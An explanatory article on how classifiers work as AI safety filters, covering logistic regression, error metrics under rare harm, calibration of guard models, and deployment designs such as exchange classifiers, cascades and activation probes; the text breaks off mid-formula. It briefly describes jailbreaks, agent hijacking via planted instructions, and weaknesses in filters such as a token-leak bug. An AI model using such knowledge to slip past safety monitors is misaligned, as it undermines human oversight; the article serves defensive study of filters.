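# Classifiers as Safety Filters: How They Sort Data and Why Their Reliability Is Hard to Measure

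## What is a classifier, and how does it decide?

A classifier is an algorithm that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail. AI companies use them as safety filters to check the prompts people send to a chatbot, and often its answers, and block or reroute anything classified as harmful. Online platforms use similar filters on posts, images and videos that may break their rules. These filters flag some harmless content and miss some harmful content. How often they do so is hard to measure, partly because of how a classifier reaches its decision.

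Someone has to choose the classes before a classification algorithm processes any data. Clustering algorithms instead group inputs that resemble each other, without being given any classes. A clustering program run on a million chatbot prompts might return one group for homework, one for cooking and one for code, but it would not necessarily return a group for harmful prompts.

A classifier works on features, which are measurable properties of the input. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) sort film reviews into positive and negative using six features, including the number of approving words, the number of disapproving words, and whether the review contains an exclamation mark. A programmer could write the rules that connect features to classes by hand, such as one from the textbook that labels a text positive if "love" appears without "don't"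 in front of it. Such rules break easily because language has too many exceptions and keeps changing.

Most developers therefore let an algorithm find the rule from examples. They assemble a training set in which each example has a label, the class that a person or sometimes another program assigned to it. The algorithm then searches for a function that reproduces those labels from the features and, the developers hope, also classifies new inputs correctly. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes this process for traditional safety classifiers, which developers train on thousands of hand-picked safe and unsafe examples. The classifier never receives a definition of harm or the written policy behind the labels, so it has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common. If the annotators misread the policy, the classifier learns their mistaken interpretation.

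### Logistic regression, step by step

Logistic regression is one of the simplest algorithms that learn in this way, and it reappears as a component inside much larger systems. It has three steps. The first is a weighted sum. Each feature x has a weight w, positive if the feature counts as evidence for the class and negative if it counts against, and the algorithm adds a constant b, the intercept:

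z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The result z is the classifier's score, and it can be any number, however large or small. The second step squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, so that it can serve as a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score of 0 becomes 0.5, large positive scores approach 1, and large negative scores approach 0. In the third step, the classifier flags the input if the result is above a threshold.

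A toy filter might have two features: whether the prompt contains the word "kill" and whether it contains "process". Training could give it an intercept of −1 and weights of +2 for "kill" and −2.5 for "process". With a threshold of 0.5, this filter would classify five prompts as follows.

| Prompt | Score | Probability of "harmful" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kill him" | −1 + 2 = 1 | 0.73 | flag |
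| "How do I kill a process" | −1 + 2 − 2.5 = −1.5 | 0.18 | pass |
| "Good morning" | −1 | 0.27 | pass |
| "How do I kill the weeds" | −1 + 2 = 1 | 0.73 | flag |
| "How do I kill the process server" | −1 + 2 − 2.5 = −1.5 | 0.18 | pass |

The filter has learned how two words change the odds of harm: "kill" multiplies them by about 7.4, and "process" divides them by about 12. This makes the first three rows look almost like comprehension, because the filter passes the question from a programmer who wants to "kill" a process, which means to stop a running program. The last two rows show the filter's limits. The gardener's message gets exactly the same score as "Kill him" because the filter has no feature for weeds. The threat against a process server, a person who delivers court papers, passes as easily as the programmer's question. The features don't include word order, grammar or the object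 of the verb, so no choice of weights could make the filter account for them.

The algorithm learns the weights by making small corrections. For each training example, it computes a loss, which for logistic regression is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. If the label of "Kill him" is "harmful", the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If an annotator had labeled it harmless (as a line from a film script, say), the loss would be 1.31. Gradient descent then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Jurafsky and Martin show that the shift equals the label (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability, times the value of the feature, times a step size called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, one pass over "Kill him" with the label "harmful" raises the weight of "kill" by 0.1 × (1 − 0.73) × 1 = 0.027, from 2 to 2.027. The intercept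 rises by the same amount. The weight of "process" doesn't change, because the word is absent and its feature is 0.

A word's weight changes only when the classifier trains on an example that contains the word. If "process" appears in the training set only when programmers ask about software, it will end up with a strongly negative weight, even if lawyers use the word in a different sense.

Choosing a threshold is separate from estimating a probability. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide in the documentation of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, compares the two problems to deciding whether to take an umbrella and estimating the chance of rain. By default, the library chooses the positive class when the probability exceeds 0.5, which for logistic regression is the same as a score above 0. According to the guide, this default is a poor fit for most uses.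 Doctors looking for tumours would rather order some needless tests than miss a cancer, so they want a threshold well below 0.5. In an insurance example, the tuned threshold is around 0.02. Lowering the toy filter's threshold to 0.15 would flag all five prompts in the table, including "Good morning", without changing any weights.

### Other ways to draw the boundary

Each input corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The decision boundary separates the points the classifier flags from those it passes. In logistic regression, this boundary is a straight line when there are two features and a flat surface when there are more, while other algorithms can produce boundaries with other shapes.

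A decision tree runs the input through a sequence of tests, usually on one feature at a time. For example, the first test might check whether a prompt contains "kill" and, if it does, the next might check whether it also contains "process". Training picks the tests that separate the labels most cleanly. Each path ends in a leaf, and the probability that an input has a given label is the share of training examples in its leaf with that label. Single-feature tests cut the input space into boxes, so the boundary consists of straight segments parallel to the axes, and every input in a box gets the same probability. In a small example from scikit-learn, a tree with two levels of tests gives the first four inputs probabilities of 0.06, 0.06, 0.96 and 0.96. A tree of that depth has at most four leaves, so it can produce at most four different probabilities.

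The nearest-neighbour method needs no training, but the system must keep all its data. The algorithm finds the stored example closest to the new input and copies its label, or finds the closest three or five and takes their most common label (University of Waterloo lecture slides, 2026). With a single neighbour, the boundary is a chain of flat pieces, each halfway between two stored examples with different labels. One mislabelled example can then produce wrong answers in a small region around it. For this reason, the textbook chapter *Supervised learning* recommends voting among several neighbours, with an odd number to avoid ties between two classes. The results also depend heavily on how distance is measured. If closeness means shared words, the threat against the process server is very close to the programmer's question.

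Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as a series of logistic regressions stacked on top of each other. The outputs of one layer are the features of the next, and because each layer applies a nonlinear function such as the sigmoid to its sums, the final boundary can curve. One unit in an early layer might learn to respond to "kill" near computing terms, and another to "kill" near words for people. Learning features this way removes much of the work of choosing them by hand. However, it also makes the boundary hard to inspect, and training is no longer guaranteed to find the lowest possible loss. The loss of a logistic regression has only one minimum, which gradient descent can reach from any starting point, while training a neural network may stop at a minimum that is lower than the points around it but not the lowest overall.

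### Language models as classifiers

A language model is a kind of classifier. It predicts the next word of a text, which amounts to sorting the text so far into one of many classes, one for each word in its vocabulary. Developers have two main ways of using this ability to sort harmful content from harmless content.

One way to build a classifier is to fine-tune a network that has already learned from large amounts of text. The developer adds a small classification layer on top and continues the training on labelled prompts. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, built such filters with 22 million to 304 million parameters, far fewer than a typical chatbot has. The network turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, pools these lists, and passes the result to a linear layer. That layer works essentially like the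 toy filter, except that its features reflect context. The paper uses almost the same pair of prompts as the toy example, "How to kill someone?" and "How to kill a computer process?"

One has to test whether such a network uses the context. The test suite *XSTest* (2023) contains harmless prompts full of alarming words, which chatbots of the time often refused. *XSTest* attributes these refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words that often stems from biases in the training data. Islam and Surdeanu ran the prompts through three versions of a plain fine-tuned network of 86 million parameters. The versions had the same architecture and differed only in their labelled examples, which came from a different public dataset for each. They flagged 38.8%, 12.4% and 5.6% of the harmless prompts.

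A low figure here doesn't prove understanding, though. The network that flagged 12.4% scored lower on a measure that combines both kinds of error than the one that flagged 38.8%, so it must have missed more harmful prompts.

The problem has shrunk considerably since 2023. The best of Islam and Surdeanu's filters flagged 1.6% of the harmless prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a newer filter flagged 4% of harmless prompts such as a pupil's question about how not to "bomb" a test. There is also some evidence that these networks learn more than vocabulary. Islam and Surdeanu removed every training example on four topics and then tested the filter on those topics. It did about as well as before on violence, fraud and disinformation, but its score on copyright violations fell from 87.3 to 62.2 out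 of 100, perhaps because a request to copy a text has little in common with the other kinds of harm.

The other way is to give the language model a written policy along with the content and ask for a verdict. OpenAI released two models for this, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. A games forum can write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and change it the next day without retraining the model. The model writes out its reasoning and then a conclusion, and the surrounding software has to turn that text into a class. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a version with an extra instruction that makes the reply end in either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

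Labelled examples remain useful even when a classifier can read the policy. OpenAI modelled gpt-oss-safeguard on an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding answers that matched the judgements of human experts. It also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy alone. Because the reasoning takes time and computing power, OpenAI runs smaller, faster classifiers first. Jurafsky and Martin caution that, with prompting in general, language models often hallucinate and may be unable to explain why they chose a class.

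### Kinds of output

The toy filter is binary, meaning it has two classes. A multiclass classifier picks exactly one class out of three or more, such as "harmless", "violence" and "fraud". It computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always add up to 1, so if the probability of fraud rises, the probability of at least one other class must fall.

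A classifier that assigns only one category can't fully label content that breaks two rules at once, such as a threat that contains a racial slur. A multilabel classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each category, so it can assign any number of them. Its results are harder to score because they can be partly right. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on several policies at once, it counted a case as correct only if the model's output matched the reference label for every policy.

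Any of these classifiers can return either the class alone, called a hard output, or a probability for each class. A hard output loses information because probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "harmful". With the probabilities, an operator can block the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a person or a second classifier. But many classifiers produce probabilities that don't match actual frequencies, so inputs given a 0.73 probability of being harmful may not be harmful 73% of the time.

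### The best possible classifier

If we knew the true probability of harm for every combination of features, we could choose the more probable class each time. Statisticians call this rule the Bayes classifier, and no other rule using the same features makes fewer errors on average. It is the best rule when the two kinds of error are equally bad. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, the ideal threshold for predicting harm drops below 0.5.

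Even the Bayes classifier makes mistakes. Suppose 1,000 prompts contain "kill" and lack "process", and 730 of them are harmful. The toy filter has to treat them all alike because its two features are identical for each one. Flagging them all produces 270 mistakes, and passing them all produces 730. In general, if p is the true probability of harm for a given set of features, the lowest possible error rate on inputs with those features is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The average of this rate over all inputs is the Bayes error, which *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) defines as the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve on the task.

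Real algorithms can come fairly close to this minimum error. Davenport and Romberg (2017) present a classic proof that the nearest-neighbour method, given unlimited data, has at most twice the Bayes error. The neighbour's label is as uncertain as the new input's, so the two labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.73, this gives an error of 39%, compared with the unavoidable 27%.

If a filter's error rate is already close to the lowest possible, further training or a larger model is unlikely to help, as Ushio and colleagues point out. But calculating that minimum requires the true probabilities, which are unknown for real data, so researchers have to estimate them, for example from the share of annotators who choose each label. The resulting estimate of the minimum can be badly wrong. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025)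 describes an image recognition case in which an earlier method produced an estimate higher than an existing model's error rate, which is impossible if both figures are right.

The minimum number of mistakes also depends on the features. A classifier that uses the whole sentence can distinguish the gardener from the person who wants someone dead, so it avoids most of the 270 mistakes. But an owner and a thief can both type "How do I get into a locked car?", and a filter that receives only that sentence must give both the same score. Earlier messages or the account's history might distinguish them, if the operator is willing to use those as features too.

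## How are a classifier's errors counted, and what changes when harm is rare?

A filter that gives the owner and the thief the same score will be wrong about one of them. Blocking the owner is a false positive, in which the filter flags a harmless input. Letting the thief through is a false negative, or miss, in which the filter passes a harmful one. A confusion matrix is a table that counts these two kinds of error and the two kinds of correct decision.

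A hypothetical filter screens 10 million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. It flags 95% of the harmful messages and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 true positives (TP) | 50 false negatives (FN) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,999 false positives (FP) | 9,989,001 true negatives (TN) | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,949 | 9,989,051 | 10,000,000 |

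The usual error measures are all ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | share of all decisions that are correct | 99.90% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of harmful inputs that the filter flags | 95% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of harmless inputs that the filter flags | 0.1% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flagged inputs that are harmful | 8.7% |
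| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.16 |

Doctors call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value". Instead of the false positive rate, they report "specificity", which is 1 minus that rate.

Accuracy is nearly useless when harm is rare. A filter that flags nothing makes only 1,000 mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.99%, higher than that of the working filter, which makes 10,049. An alternative is to compute accuracy separately for harmful and harmless inputs and average the two, a measure that *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving* lists as macro-accuracy. The working filter then scores 97.5% and the filter that flags nothing scores 50%. This ranks them correctly, but a reader can't tell from the 97.5% that more than nine in ten of the working filter's flags are wrong.

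F1 does reflect the wrong flags. It leaves out the true negatives, and as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, it stays close to the lower of the two, so a recall of 95% can't make up for a precision of 8.7%. However, F1 changes with the share of harmful inputs. The same filter would have an F1 of 0.97 on a test set that is half harmful, so F1 scores from test sets with different shares of harmful examples aren't comparable.

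The 50 misses are in the table only because the example assumes them. In real use nobody reads the 9,989,051 messages that pass, so the operator has to estimate how many of them are harmful.

### Why most flags are wrong

A precision of 8.7% surprises many people, since a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1% both sound good. The explanation is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once we have seen its effect. Call the prevalence (the share of all inputs that are harmful) π, the recall R and the false positive rate F. A randomly chosen message is both harmful and flagged with probability πR. It is both harmless and flagged with probability (1 − π)F. Precision is the first of these as a share of their sum:

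precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

In the example, π is 0.0001, so πR is 0.000095 and (1 − π)F is 0.0009999. The result is 0.000095 / 0.0010949, or 8.7%.

The same rule is easier to do in one's head with odds:

odds of harm after a flag = π / (1 − π) × R / F

R / F is 950, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 950. That is very strong evidence, but because the odds start at 1 to 9,999, a flag only raises them to about 1 to 10.5.

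The formula also shows that a developer would improve this filter's precision more by reducing false positives than by raising recall. Raising recall from 95% to 100% would lift precision from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would lift it to 48.7%. As a rule of thumb, when harm is rare, most flags are wrong unless the false positive rate is lower than the prevalence. For nine in ten flags to be right, this filter could flag only about one harmless message in 95,000.

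The next table keeps the filter exactly as it is and changes only the prevalence among the 10 million messages.

| Prevalence | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750,000 | 5,000 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 95,000 | 9,900 | 90.6% |
| 0.1% | 9,500 | 9,990 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before chatbots needed safety filters. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the argument to programs that search a computer system's logs for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records are suspicious. Even a detector that catches every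 intrusion would then need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a recall of 70%, which Axelsson thought more realistic, 58% would be real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even with perfect recall.

Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching at least half of the intrusions. He also expected the security officer to start ignoring the alarms, even if there were few enough to check them all. He didn't test that prediction, and he admitted that his base rates were subjective. The conclusion doesn't depend much on those rates, though, because it holds wherever harmless events vastly outnumber harmful ones.

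He also pointed out the reverse effect, that when harm is rare, even a poor detector is almost always right when it raises no alarm. In the 10-million-message example, only 1 in 200,000 of the messages that pass is harmful, but the figure would be just 1 in 10,000 with a filter that flags nothing.

The same problem recurs with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or payment services. Someone can hijack an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads, and developers have built detectors that look for signs of this in the record of its tool calls. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of such detectors in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

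They then tested several detectors themselves. One was a logistic regression with a recall of 77% and a false positive rate of 19%. On their test set, where about half of the sessions were attacks, those rates give a precision of 80%. If 2% of sessions are attacks, precision falls to 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every real one. If 0.1% are attacks, precision falls to 0.4%.

A detector's false positive rate also depends on the kind of harmless traffic it receives. Abbasi and colleagues found that the logistic regression flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all of them were hard. Estimating precision therefore requires both the right prevalence and a false positive rate measured on the kind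 of harmless traffic the filter will meet.

### ROC and precision-recall curves

All of these figures are for a single threshold, and the best threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. To compare classifiers without choosing a threshold, researchers often plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a method radar engineers developed during the Second World War. The curve has the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis, and each threshold gives one point on it, called an operating point.

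Two of the five prompts given to the toy filter in the previous section were harmful, "Kill him" and the threat against the process server. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags "Kill him" and the gardener's harmless question, so recall is 1/2 and the false positive rate is 1/3. At 0.2, it also flags "Good morning", which raises the false positive rate to 2/3 and leaves recall at 1/2. At 0.15, it flags everything, and both rates are 1.

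The area under the ROC curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. The five prompts form six pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The harmful prompt scores higher in two pairs, lower in two, and the same in two, which gives an area of 3/6, or 0.5. A filter with random scores would also get 0.5 on average, while one that scored every harmful prompt above every harmless one would get 1.

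The ROC area doesn't depend on prevalence, so a filter that nobody would want to use can still have a high area. Suppose a filter for the 10 million messages gives 9,999 harmless messages higher scores than any harmful one, and otherwise ranks everything perfectly. A harmful message outscores a random harmless one 99.9% of the time, so the ROC area is 0.999. But the operator has to lower the threshold past all 9,999 of those harmless messages to catch a single harmful one, so precision never gets above 9.1%. The problem is barely visible on the curve because it all happens at false positive rates below 0.1%, which take up a thousandth of the plot's width.

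The precision-recall curve plots precision on the vertical axis against recall on the horizontal axis. The area under it is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, as *Resolving power* (2023) explains. For the filter with a ROC area of 0.999, the precision-recall area is about 0.05. A filter that assigns scores at random has a precision-recall area equal to the prevalence, here 0.0001, so how good a given area is depends on how common harm is in the dataset.

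In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) compared the two curves by simulation. They drew scores for 1,000 positive examples (the class the classifier is looking for) and 1,000 negative ones, then repeated this with 10,000 negatives from the same distribution. The ROC curves didn't change, but at a recall of 50%, one classifier's false positives rose from 160 to 1,600 and its precision fell from about 75% to about 25%.

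Saito and Rehmsmeier also tested five programs that search for a type of gene, using a worm dataset with 111 real genes and 13,444 false candidates. The program with the highest ROC area, 0.886, had a precision-recall area of only 0.054. Another program had a lower ROC area, 0.772, but its precision-recall area was about twice as high, at 0.106. Someone choosing by ROC area would have picked the first program, even though it returned more false candidates for each real gene on average. Of 33 studies with large, unbalanced datasets that Saito and Rehmsmeier reviewed, 22 used ROC curves and four used precision-recall curves.

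Some researchers dispute that rare classes call for precision-recall curves. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) argue in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that this view rests on a misreading of how the two plots differ, and that the ROC curve is robust to imbalance. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the area under the precision-recall curve is not generally better for comparing models when one class is rare. They add that using this measure can unduly favour improvements for subgroups in which positives are more common, at the expense of other subgroups.

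These objections are right about comparing models. If researchers test two equally good filters on datasets with different shares of harmful content, the precision-recall areas will differ, but the ROC areas won't differ for that reason. The two curves also contain the same information once the prevalence is known, because each point on one corresponds to a point on the other. The two areas can rank filters differently only if the filters' curves cross, and then the precision-recall area favours the filter that does better at low false positive rates. According to *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006), an algorithm that optimises one area is not guaranteed to optimise the other.

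An operator runs one filter at one threshold, but both areas average over many thresholds that nobody would use. Recall at a fixed, low false positive rate is more informative for the operator. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), for example, compares language models that write out their reasoning before they classify with the same models answering directly. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the average ROC area was almost identical, at 0.882 with reasoning and 0.879 without, and reasoning improved accuracy slightly, from 80.5% to 81.8%. But at a false positive rate of 1%, recall was 24% with reasoning and 36% without.

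### When a score of 90% doesn't mean 90%

ROC and precision-recall curves depend only on the order of the scores. If a filter divided every score by ten, both curves would stay the same. An operator who wants to treat the scores as probabilities also needs them to match observed frequencies, a property called calibration.

The table below compares two invented filters on three groups of 1,000 messages.

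| Group | Harmful messages | Filter A's probability of harm | Filter B's probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 (2%) | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 100 (10%) | 10% | 45% |
| 3 | 600 (60%) | 60% | 97% |

Both filters rank the groups in the same order, so their curves are identical. They also make the same decisions at a threshold of 50%. Their decisions differ if the operator automatically blocks everything above 90% and sends anything between 30% and 90% to human reviewers. With filter A, the reviewers get group 3, where most messages are harmful. With filter B, the system blocks all of group 3, including 400 harmless messages, and the reviewers get group 2, which has nine harmless messages for every harmful one.

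The most common measure of this problem is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort a classifier's N predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability of whichever class the classifier chose. For each bin b with n_b predictions, they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

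ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Filter A's error is 0. Filter B has gaps of 3, 35 and 37 percentage points, so its error is 25%.

Real filters are often not much better than filter B. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts and answers under a safety policy. These models answer in words, so the researchers used the softmax function to turn each model's scores for "safe" and "unsafe" as its next word into probabilities. They consider a calibration error above 10% poor. Across the test sets, average calibration errors ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% for prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% for answers.

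The models were mostly overconfident. For several of them, including the widely used Llama Guard 3, most predictions had a confidence above 90%. Calibration error also varied widely between datasets. The first version of Llama Guard had a calibration error of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another. Even a model that classified well could be poorly calibrated. On prompts written to get past safeguards, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% but had a calibration error of 34.9%.

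One remedy that takes little computation is temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number, the temperature, before converting it into a probability. A score of 4 normally becomes 98%, but with a temperature of 2 it becomes 88%. The order of the inputs doesn't change. Developers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled examples, but it is hard to find examples that resemble the inputs the filter will receive. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on the XSTest prompts and applied it to the other datasets. The first Llama Guard's average error on prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, and the error of the best-calibrated model on answers rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried correcting for each model's bias on a blank input, which helped most models on prompts but made WildGuard considerably worse.

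Newer guard models are still poorly calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured average calibration errors between 8.75% and 25.8% in thirteen models. Their own model had the lowest. Qwen3Guard 8B had the largest precision-recall area, but its calibration error was 13.8%, higher than the 9.5% of the older Llama Guard 3, which ranked inputs less well. *CorrectGuard* (2026) found a similar gap between ranking and calibration in models that estimate whether a filter's decision is correct. On datasets they hadn't trained on, these models still ranked decisions well, but even the best-calibrated combination was off by about 20 percentage points.

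Calibration also depends on prevalence. Lek and colleagues convert their model's scores into probabilities on the assumption that harmful and harmless inputs are equally common, and they note that operators often don't know the real ratio. If the ratio is known, Bayes' rule corrects the probabilities by multiplying the odds of harm by π / (1 − π), where π is the fraction of inputs that are harmful. For a logistic regression trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, this correction changes only the intercept, which falls by 9.2 when one message in 10,000 is harmful.

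Suppose a filter assumes equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages and gives a message a 90% probability of being harmful, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one message in 10,000 is harmful, those odds must be multiplied by 1/9,999. They become about 1 to 1,100, so the message has a 0.09% chance of being harmful. For an even chance, the filter would have to report 99.99%, and it would have to be accurate enough to distinguish 99.99% from 99.9%.

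## How do AI companies use classifiers to filter prompts and answers?

AI companies rarely expect a single classifier to be that accurate. They run several at different points, from checking training data to reviewing a user's account history, because each point offers different information.

### Where a filter can sit

| Place | What the classifier receives | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Documents, before the model learns from them | Who will use the model, and for what |
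| Prompt | The request, before the model answers | The answer |
| Answer | The text the user would get | The request that gives the text its meaning |
| Whole exchange | The prompt and the answer so far | The user's other conversations |
| Internal activations | Numbers the model computes as it reads and writes | The user's other conversations |
| Account history | Many conversations by one user | The same person's other accounts, and anything the company doesn't store |

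Companies can first use classifiers to filter the data a chatbot is trained on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, the company uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful material in its training data, such as sexual content involving minors. Filtering at this stage affects all later users alike. If a filter removes a paper on how a toxin works, the model will be less useful to toxicologists as well as to poisoners.

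A prompt filter can stop a request before the model starts to answer. But it has to predict what the answer would contain, and the model would have refused many of the alarming prompts anyway. An answer filter checks the actual answer, which may be ambiguous without the request. "Add 50 grams, stir for ten minutes and let it cool" could come from a jam recipe or from instructions for making something dangerous. A filter that reads both the request and the answer can tell which it is.

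Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it. A filter can hold the text back until the answer is complete, which makes users wait, or it can classify unfinished text and stop the answer partway. Anthropic and OpenAI both have filters that work the second way.

Some filters use a language model's internal activations. Each layer of the model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. A small classifier that uses activations as features is called a probe. Because the model computes its activations anyway, running a probe takes very little extra computation. However, only someone with access to the model's internals can build one, and it doesn't carry over to other models. OpenAI trains and tunes its probes, which it calls activation classifiers, separately for each model.

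None of these filters would detect a harmful project that a user has split into harmless-looking conversations, so OpenAI also tracks accounts. Accounts that cross certain risk thresholds get a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one, after which the company may restrict or ban them. Many people use the models through another business's app. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier for the end user to each request, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole app.

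AI companies can send a flagged request to a different model instead of refusing it. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, certain flagged requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

### From fixed categories to written policies

Moderation classifiers have changed a lot since 2022, when OpenAI introduced one that scored each text on a fixed list of categories, including hate, violence and self-harm. A developer who disagreed with OpenAI's definition of violence could change the threshold but not the definition.

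Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, was a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to classify both prompts and answers. It took a list of categories of unsafe content along with the conversation, and output either "safe" or "unsafe" with the category violated. Developers could edit the list, but Meta had trained the model on its own categories, so it might be less accurate with a very different list.

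With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer supplies the entire policy. OpenAI recommends it when a harm is new or changing, when the subject is too subtle for small classifiers, when developers have too few examples to train their own classifier, or when a good, explainable label matters more than speed.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic also starts from a written policy, but uses it to produce training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method. The company first writes a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that lists forbidden and permitted content. The rules on chemical weapons forbid content about acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, but permit explanations of high-school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals. The permitted list helps keep the classifier from flagging everything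 that mentions chemistry.

A language model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests then writes prompts for every category, with a harmful and a harmless answer to each. Another model removes any refusals. Since the first model is told what kind of example to write, nobody has to label the examples by hand. Software then creates more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic adds a large pool of harmless prompts and answers from contractors and fine-tunes a language model on the whole collection.

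When a new danger emerges, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new data, which is much faster than collecting real questions about nerve agents. The disadvantage is that the classifier learns each category from the kinds of examples the writing model tends to produce. If real chemists phrase their questions in ways that neither this model nor the contractors wrote, the classifier has no examples of those phrasings.

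The first system had two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers. After every token, the answer classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate exceeded a threshold. Running both classifiers increased the chatbot's computation by 23.7%. A classifier also depends on the software around it. During testing, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the answer classifier had flagged the text.

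### Reading prompt and answer together

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's first system further and found that some attacks succeeded because neither classifier received the whole conversation. They replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then, as the answer appears, checks each new batch of tokens together with everything before it. They didn't need a new training method, because their existing prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

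The exchange classifier more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it cost 50% more to run than the first system. The extra cost came from replacing the old answer classifier, a fairly small model, with a larger one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5 that read every answer.

To reduce the compute needed, the researchers built a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated roughly 10% of traffic. Its false positives did little damage because the second stage could still clear them. The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but part of that saving came from a newer model and more efficient software. Those changes had already cut the second stage's compute to a third,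 so the cascade itself accounts for a factor of 1.8.

If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute to check an exchange, the first stage uses about 0.33. The second stage runs on only a tenth of exchanges, so it uses an average of 0.1 units per exchange. The first stage therefore accounted for 77% of the total compute, and any further large saving had to come from there.

### How the probe works

The researchers replaced the first stage with a probe. It is a logistic regression like the toy filter in the first section, except that its features are the activations from all the layers of the guarded model instead of the presence of two words:

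zₜ = w · aₜ + b

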